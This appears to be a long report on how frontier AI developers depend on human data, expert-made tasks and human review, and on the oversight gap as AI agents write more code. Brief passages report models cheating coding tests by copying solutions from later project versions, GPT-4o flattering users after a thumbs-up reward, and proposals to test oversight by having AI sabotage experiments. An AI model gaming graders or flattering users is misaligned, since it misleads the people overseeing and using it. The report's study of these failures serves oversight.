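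Later theory suggests that a modest amount of human data can do much to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that collapse occurs when synthetic data completely replace real data, but reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that freshly collected real data prevent collapse if they have enough weight in each round. These results concern simplified models, so they don't establish that 1% is safe for a frontier model. In actual pre-training, Kang and colleagues saw no degradation after one round of rephrased text, but did see signs of collapse with textbooks that a model had written from scratch. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the human text they have, but the risk of collapse gives them less reason to keep acquiring more.

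### Human input at second hand

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model that learned from human writing and ratings, so the student's developer can benefit from that human work without collecting it.

Rephrasing is mostly not distillation in this sense. Niklaus and colleagues found that using models with more than 1 billion parameters to rephrase text generally gave no further benefit, so most of the knowledge must come from the source document. With synthetic solutions to problems, much of the knowledge comes from the model that writes the solution. The *K2-Horizon* team had models write out their reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks, and left most of the results unchecked. The team argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps and notation.

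The teacher model often comes from another company. Nvidia used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for all its rephrasing for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using stronger open models alongside the developer's own. A teacher model's licence terms can also apply to models trained on the text it generates. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), anyone who releases a model trained on one of Nvidia's synthetic datasets must follow the licences of Qwen and DeepSeek, whose models generated the data.

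The owner of a closed model can refuse service to people who copy it. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained on its models' outputs, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. But nobody can take back an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Distillation therefore weakens any control over human text, because a developer who trains on another model's outputs never has to ask an author or an archive for anything.

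### What people could still withhold

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies many datasets, and the *K2-Horizon* team has put 21.6 terabytes of training data online, so people can only withhold text that developers don't yet have. That could still be a lot, since Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole internet, including the parts that search engines don't index, contains about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, six times their estimate for the indexed web.

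Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists several sources that depend on someone's continued consent, including web pages collected up to July 2026, commercially licensed datasets, and conversations that users allow Anthropic to use.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Anthropic states that its crawler obeys such requests "where appropriate" and respects paywalls and passwords. A block may keep a new article out of the next model, unless the developer gets a copy from someone else. Villalobos and colleagues thought the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year, so a developer without access to new writing would lose little of the total volume of text, though its model would soon be out of date.

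Specialised archives are harder to replace. DatologyAI rephrased legal documents owned by Thomson Reuters and reports a gain of 5 percentage points on legal benchmarks, for less than 1% of the original pre-training budget. DatologyAI is a vendor describing its own product, but the owner of such an archive plausibly has a chokepoint in one field. Refusing access would leave a developer with a weaker legal model but hardly affect its other work.

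Holders of private records, such as hospitals and employers, can also refuse to supply them, and may have to in order to protect patients and staff. Refusing keeps the records private, but the holders learn nothing from it about what the developer is building.

### Payment and disclosure

So far, copyright law has affected what developers pay more than what they build. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books the company had bought, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. Other courts may rule differently, but under this decision a developer can replace a pirated book by buying a copy. A developer that licenses a text normally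 pays to use it and gives the copyright owner no say over the model.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to make the data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the European Commission will not audit the content itself, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

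Companies were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models had no meaningful summaries. When enforcement began, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). They have since found 80, but the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* still criticises them as vague and incomplete. California has a similar law, and the first filings under it from OpenAI and Anthropic were also very general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

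Even a completed form reveals little. For the amount of text, Anthropic ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest option, which covers both 11 trillion and 100 trillion. It confirmed that it had used synthetic data, some of it from its own unreleased models, but didn't say what share of the data was synthetic. The summary is dated the day Claude Opus 5 went on sale in the EU, after training had ended. These summaries may help an author decide whether to complain, but they don't let anyone outside the company examine a model in development or stop its development.

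The developer's own staff can inspect the text before training a model on it. The *K2-Horizon* team built a tool that displays random documents from its collection, and counts reading them among its most valuable practices. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), people reviewed samples of machine-translated text in Indian languages to improve the prompts and automatic checks. Automatic checks need human review. Nvidia had already begun training Nemotron 3 Nano when it found that its quality filters were giving high scores to translated advertisements and small talk. Someone who reads samples could catch a fault like this earlier, or find dangerous material that the filters had missed. However, they would see only a tiny part of the text and could delay the training run only if the company allowed it.

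## Human ratings, demonstrations and expert-made tasks

Pre-training text supplies the next word that a model has to predict, but it doesn't show whether the model's reply to a user was any good. In post-training, people have traditionally supplied that information by writing demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate, or by giving preference labels, which are judgements that one answer is better than another. Preference labels are cheaper to collect, since most people can pick the better of two poems much faster than they can write one.

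### Turning preferences into rewards

During reinforcement learning, a model produces far too many answers for people to rate them all. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. It gives each answer a score, $r$. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

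$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A 1-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities.

Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest probability it can to the choices people made. Each label carries a penalty of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. If it gave A 73%, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B, and the larger penalty changes the scores more. After training, the reward model can score millions of new answers, and the developer trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

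In 2022, OpenAI used this method with about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the scores estimated what a small group tended to prefer. A model trained heavily to raise such scores may find answers that score well but that people dislike. To limit this, developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and they can collect new labels on its latest answers.

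### What replaces the rater

The most direct substitute for a human rater is an AI rater. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers using such principles, and its choices train a reward model as human labels would. The original version used 16 short principles in place of all human labels about harm, but people still rated helpfulness.

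This spares people from reading and rating each pair, some of which are disturbing. They still have to write the principles, choose the prompts and check that the AI rater applies the principles as intended. Skipping that check is risky because a single AI rater can repeat the same mistake in every label, whereas forty people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often assign the reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task. The model tries to fix a bug in a software project, and a program tests the result. People don't need to rate the attempt, but they do need to choose the problem and write tests that a model can't cheat. Models have cheated, for example, by finding solutions in later versions of the same project.

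Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good work, either. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems. The tasks can also be faulty. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had screened by hand, and a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%.

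Tasks also wear out. The model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.98^{16}\approx 28\%\ \text{in 16 attempts},\qquad 1-0.98^{64}\approx 73\%\ \text{in 64}.$$

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need harder tasks as the model improves. But the model's successful attempts can serve as demonstrations for later training, so people need to write fewer demonstrations themselves.

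No program can check a legal memo, so developers use rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which sells expert-made training data, gives an example in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from leading firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined the accompanying emails and files, which models helped to write. The lawyers then set a question about an oil tanker company's maximum liability and wrote the rubric. A model can grade 100 attempts against such a rubric, so the lawyers don't have to. But the lawyers have to anticipate dozens of possible mistakes, and people help check whether the scores on a sample of attempts make sense. For this check, developers sometimes use preference labels, the older kind of human input that rubrics replace.

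Foody argues that a model can't write the rubric for its own improvement because it might get half the criteria wrong. Foody sells expert labour and so has an interest in making this argument, but a model that misses an error in a memo it wrote may well write a rubric that doesn't check for that error. The argument is weaker where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Foody accepts some exceptions, including parts of coding, cybersecurity exercises in which one AI agent attacks and another defends, and weak models that learn from tasks written by stronger ones.

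### The trade in environments and experts

A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic score in which a model practises by reinforcement learning. For office work, it usually contains copies of the programs people use, filled with realistic files and messages. Barber and Denain collected these approximate prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex program such as Slack | $300,000 |
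| One task | $200–2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | $2,400 |

Training on a task can cost more than the task itself, so a cheap but faulty task is poor value. Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as shared rights.

Older data-labelling companies such as Surge and Turing now sell environments, as do many start-ups, and AI developers also build their own. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Foody says that some frontier companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month.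 At $2,000 each, the price he gives for some legal tasks, that would cost $100 million, or about 60% of Mercor's June revenue, though most of the tasks are probably cheaper.

Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) described a network of more than five million experts. Split evenly, those hours would come to about half an hour each, so most of the network must be a reserve that does little paid work.

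Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One worry is that contractors secretly use language models to do the job. 硅星人 also mentions reports of experts putting their names to synthetic data. In a few fields, however, experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). He told Transformer there are "only so many top red teamers in the world".

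Models now do much of the building, but nobody has published a reliable figure for their share. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to Foody, but those salaries exclude payments to contractors, who receive about two thirds of the company's revenue. Unless Mercor is losing a lot of money, it still pays experts more than it spends on models. Building faster can also lower quality. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless, buggy copies of websites that people had made by letting AI write the code.

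### Must someone record real work first?

How long developers will need experts depends partly on whether AI can learn a job without detailed records of people doing it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks it mostly can't. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that most jobs give them nothing to practise on. The web has plenty of advice about negotiating but few step-by-step records of negotiations. Code is an exception because the text is the product.

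Reed adds that learning more from each example won't help if there are no examples. Simulation wouldn't help either, because it doesn't show what real customers or voters will choose. Much skill is also tacit, meaning people have it but can't write it down. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and the first attempt would probably fail.

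Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that AI systems will first automate AI research. They will then find learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. With a similarly general method, Davidson argues, AI could learn a job quickly from a modest amount of data. If 1,000 people in that job recorded their work for four months, this would provide

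$$1{,}000\times\tfrac{4}{12}\approx 333\ \text{years}$$

of experience, or about eight full careers.

Davidson and Reed disagree less about the near future. Davidson concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little record of good research judgement. Reed accepts that AI companies have an advantage in coding because they use their own products. Both think much recent progress may have come from better data rather than better learning methods.

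Reed's claim that better learning methods can't help seems too strong. A new lawyer has no archive of recorded negotiations either, and learns by watching some and taking part in others. Reed doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without real problems to test it on, but they could develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, as Davidson suggests. Reed's point about customers is harder to answer, since nobody can know for sure what people will buy before offering it to them. This problem matters less for AI research, where a company can run an experiment and see the result.

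Davidson's argument also has a gap, because human brains prove that efficient learning is possible but not that automated researchers would quickly discover how to do it. Davidson is unsure how much training efficiency has improved so far. If past gains came largely from people supplying better data, they are weak evidence of what AI could achieve without those people. Davidson expects progress to slow once models need training data better than the best human work, but would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion took. That estimate is a judgement. The recording plan also depends on the new learning method arriving first because, according to Transformer, such recordings are probably too unstructured for today's methods. Employers may also refuse to provide the recordings, though Davidson expects that high prices or exclusive deals would persuade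 many.

Three experiments could help settle the dispute:

- Choose a skill that is missing from the training data and count how many human-made examples each new generation of models needs to learn it. A steep fall would support Davidson.
- Develop a learning method using only digital tasks, then give it a small, fixed set of recordings from a real workplace. Failure would support Reed.
- Train a model on some kinds of AI research task and test it on others. If it improves only on the kinds it practised, people will have to build tasks for nearly every part of the work.

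Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 worth of compute. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and Foody says it also improved on two other tests of professional work. This counts slightly against Reed's view that such training transfers poorly, but those tests resemble the training tasks, and Mercor sells such tasks. The rapid growth in purchases of expert time doesn't favour either side, because both believe today's methods need a lot of data. Better evidence would be a fall in spending on experts while models kept improving at the experts' jobs.

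### Who could inspect or cut off the supply

If all ordinary raters stopped working, AI raters could quickly replace most of them, though developers would lose a way to check that the AI raters still agreed with people. Losing outside experts would do more damage. Progress in coding and mathematics would slow least, because programs can check the answers and models can write many new problems. Progress in law, medicine and finance would slow more as models mastered the existing tasks. Expert-made tasks are therefore probably a bottleneck for professional skills, but less so for AI research, because developers employ their own experts in that field.

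*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. By that count, an inspector could cover most of the market by visiting four companies. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the customers of a single company, Mercor.

Cutting off the supply would be much harder. SemiAnalysis names nine companies that build environments and says there are many others. New ones can grow fast. According to 硅星人, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was seeking investment in September at a $2.5 billion valuation. A developer refused by every vendor could also hire experts directly.

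Training data is also easy to copy. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million, less than Mercor was paying its contractors every day. It was unclear how much of the stolen material was training data.

Developers believe their orders give away their plans. When Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI and Google took their business elsewhere because they feared exposing their research priorities (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta suspended its own work with Mercor after the theft, which may have exposed AI companies' training methods, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

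Dagher explains that developers run experiments to find out what their model still can't do, then order data to fill the gaps. A list of orders therefore shows a model's current weaknesses and the skills its developer wants to add. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that the Chinese company Tencent prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. An inspector who saw a large order for tasks about cyberattacks could ask about safeguards before the model was trained on those tasks, much earlier than a pre-release test would allow.

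But vendors often don't know exactly how their customers use what they buy. Developers also keep some work in-house, for reasons that Barber and Denain say include confidentiality and the developers' own expertise in AI research. So the orders might reveal least about attempts to automate AI research, which an inspector would particularly want to know about.

Inspectors would also need legal authority. A US Justice Department rule restricts the sale of Americans' personal data to China, but it doesn't cover data unrelated to individuals, which includes much training data. Dagher wants a new rule to ban sales to listed Chinese developers. For every other sale, the vendor would have to find out who owned the customer and what the data would train. The rule is meant to slow Chinese competitors, but it would also create records about American developers that inspectors could use. ARI's *AI Data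 Annotation Risks* (2025) warns that foreign vendors could introduce vulnerabilities into American models, which is another reason to inspect what vendors supply.

Governments also have influence as customers. US Representative Michael McCaul has warned data vendors to stop working for China if they want government contracts, according to *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), a critical commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese AI developers as clients, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

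### Reading the values instead of the labels

An outsider could learn how a model is meant to behave more easily from a statement of its values than from millions of labels. OpenAI has published such a document, the Model Spec, since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, partly by having Claude write and rank answers in line with it. Changing one sentence of the constitution could therefore change a large number of labels. Since few people write the document, a board could insist on approving every change, and a regulator could require advance notice.

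However, the document doesn't determine everything that training rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to do this in the Model Spec. It traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. A published document also may not apply to every model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for Claude models in general use and said that some specialised models didn't fully fit it.

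An auditor could check the labels against the document without reading them all. If one label in 1,000 rewards a particular fault, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example:

$$1-0.999^{3000}\approx 0.95$$

The auditor would still have to recognise the fault, and someone who wanted to hide it could make it rarer. Sampling labels also wouldn't cover rewards from programs or rubrics, so the auditor would need to see those graders and a list of every source of reward and its weight.

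It is better to decide what a model should be like in the written values, and to check the labels and graders to find out what the developer is actually rewarding. Either can be an oversight point only if someone has the power to refuse a change. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users who tried the update had liked it.

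## Writing code, running experiments and reviewing the output

Developers use software to filter the training text, run the training, grade the model's attempts and record the results. An engineer who reads the code may find a grader that the model can cheat, or a reward that contradicts the company's written values. At the leading companies, AI agents now write most of the code, and people spend more of their time directing the agents and reviewing their work.

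### How much the agents do

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure counts only the lines Anthropic can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the remaining lines include some that Claude wrote but Anthropic couldn't trace, and some that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do, or whether anyone read it.

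Kwa estimated researchers' total output from the eightfold rise in code per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also gives an example of work that would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

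Anthropic's clearest evidence on experiments comes from a test that it repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was and don't apply to real training runs. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which makes it unusually easy to hand over to an agent.

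*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a company figure that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August. "Leading" corresponds to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a person still supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do both without understanding the result.

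OpenAI published its own measurements in September. One of them uses the agent-workday, which is eight hours of running time by one AI agent.

| OpenAI's finding | How it measured this | What this doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Total running time of agents in the research organisation in mid-August, compared with human working time | How much useful work the agents did |
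| The median researcher uses over $600 of AI a day | Usage valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers | What the usage costs OpenAI, or what it achieves |
| High-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output | Agents' tokens sorted by Epoch AI's list of tasks | How much agents influence plans |
| People intervened at least once in over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks | An AI classifier judged the outcomes over six months; the hours are estimates of how long a person would take | How carefully people checked the results |

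The first figure amounts to 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. It includes the running time of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts by itself. It doesn't mean that the agents did three days of human work, because hours spent on a failed attempt count toward the total, and an agent that works faster than a person may do more than a day's work in eight hours. But running time is clearly rising, since the agents' total was below total human working time until June.

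The planning figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. A decision to start a project may take one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines.

The figure for interventions leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it averages over six months in which the models improved. It also combines cases where a researcher read the code and found a mistake with cases where a researcher saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

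OpenAI updated its measurements in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and that some researchers used up to $23,000 of AI a day. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The 46% and the September figure on interventions don't show a trend, because the September figure covers only successful tasks and the 46% is a share of all tasks of that length.

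### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures something similar from outside the companies. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model would complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks, runs each AI model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the model's time horizon, we can write the curve as

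$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The model would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, because just 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long (Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*).

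METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

This doesn't mean an agent can take over an employee's week. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the experts who attempt them are new to the project. Someone who knows the project might finish the same work much faster. OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

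The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

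A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, so anyone who relies on its work needs to know which attempts failed. METR's scoring programs check this automatically, but many real tasks have no such program, so a person has to check. The time horizon also doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

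### Why review runs short

By Amdahl's law, when part of a process speeds up, the rest takes a larger share of the total time. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a new bottleneck as agents have produced more code.

OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays can illustrate the problem. Suppose a careful review of one agent-workday takes a person two hours. This number is an assumption, since nobody has published a real one. If each person directs $a$ agent-workdays a day, spends $H$ hours a day on review and needs $r$ hours per agent-workday, then

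$$\text{largest share reviewed}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{H}{r\,a}\right)$$

| Agent-workdays per human workday | Review needed | Share reviewed in 8 hours | Share reviewed in 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 6.2 hours | 100% | 65% |
| 4 | 8 hours | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 16 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 16 | 32 hours | 25% | 13% |

At 3.1 agent-workdays, review would fill 6.2 hours of an eight-hour day. At 8 agent-workdays, people who did nothing but review could cover at most half of the work. Reviewing one agent-workday might take less than two hours if the agent spent much of its running time on attempts that it threw away, or longer if it worked quickly in code that the reviewer didn't know.

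*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour, which widens the gap unless review speeds up too.

Open-source projects offer some evidence that it hasn't. Bodkin and colleagues studied proposed code changes at 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. The rate would fall to 35% if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that they became careless.

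Projects also differed in whether anyone reviewed a change at all. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use, about the same share as in 2024. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share was below 30%. These are public projects, where contributors may hide their use of AI. Frontier companies may also review their code quite differently.

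Reviewers may also lose some of the skill they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use a new software library. Those who had AI help ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Experienced engineers may lose less than learners, but some now get little practice at reading code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

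Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how large the problem could become. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, and 1,000 researchers who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{written per day:}\quad &10{,}000\times1{,}000\times86{,}400\approx 860\ \text{billion tokens}\\ \text{read per day:}\quad &\frac{1{,}000\times250\times60\times40}{7}\approx 86\ \text{million words}\end{aligned}$$

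If one word counts as one token, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, and that power doubles every seven months, the ratio will exceed a million after four years. If it doubled every nine months, the ratio would reach about 400,000 in the same period.

Most of those tokens would be rough work that no manager would want to read, and agents may spend much of their time waiting for experiments. But if the agents wrote at a tenth of that speed and only a tenth of their output deserved attention, that tenth would still be 100 times what the researchers could read. People would have to rely on summaries, so their knowledge of the research would depend on whatever wrote the summaries.

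### Can AI reviewers close the gap?

AI reviewers can read every change, and a company can add reviewers as fast as it adds agents. Anthropic already has Claude look for bugs and security flaws in every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service.

The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, which makes the result more impressive, but it shows only what an AI reviewer can add to human work. Anthropic doesn't say how many bugs the AI reviewer would have missed that people caught, or how often it raises false alarms. The bugs had also caused incidents that someone noticed, so they would not include a flaw that quietly made a safety experiment misleading.

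AI reviewers could also decide which work people need to review. Lermen describes a proposal from Google DeepMind in which cheap monitors pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. Suppose an AI reviewer clears three quarters of the agents' work and sends the rest to people. In the example above, 8 agent-workdays would then need only four hours of human review, but 32 agent-workdays would again need 16. To keep human review hours from rising with the amount of work, the AI reviewer would have to send people an ever smaller share of it, and people would never see the work it had wrongly cleared.

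This matters most if the agents and their reviewer make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect AI systems that share training data and methods to make more closely related errors than people do. They also argue that training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves mostly the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. A set of safety results could then look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

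Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking automated systems after a few rounds of good results. A company can rely on an AI overseer only if it already knows how to make an AI system trustworthy, which is one of the goals of the research.

There is a strong case for using AI reviewers to catch ordinary bugs. Many of these bugs eventually crash a program or cause a test to fail, so a company can find out what its AI reviewer misses and improve it. For faults that don't show up in these ways, AI reviewers mostly change what people have to check, from all the code to the reviewer itself. This may still be worthwhile, because testing one reviewer takes much less time than reading all the code it reviews.

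Chan and colleagues propose two ways for a company to test its oversight, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. The company can direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether its oversight catches the attempt. It can also trace faults it discovers later and work out how much human and automated review each had received. The first method tests only the kinds of sabotage that someone thought of, and the second covers only faults that came to light.

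### Testing whether people understand the work

An oversight point requires a view of the work and the power to stop it, and a reviewer who can reject code changes has both. In practice, reviewers may keep the power to stop work they no longer see. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what makes such approval meaningful. An engineer who approves a thousand lines of code without reading them complies with the rule but provides no oversight.

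Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to close this loophole. Independent auditors, working inside the company for months, choose a piece of research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They study it, then call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, regardless of how much of the work AI did. The meeting resembles the oral exam for a doctorate and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The people being examined may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

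The contributors must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions, and be familiar with the results and any anomalies. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do that. The knowledge can be divided among them, as long as at least one person can answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors give short notice and ask what people understood when they approved the work, so that contributors can't pass by studying the night before.

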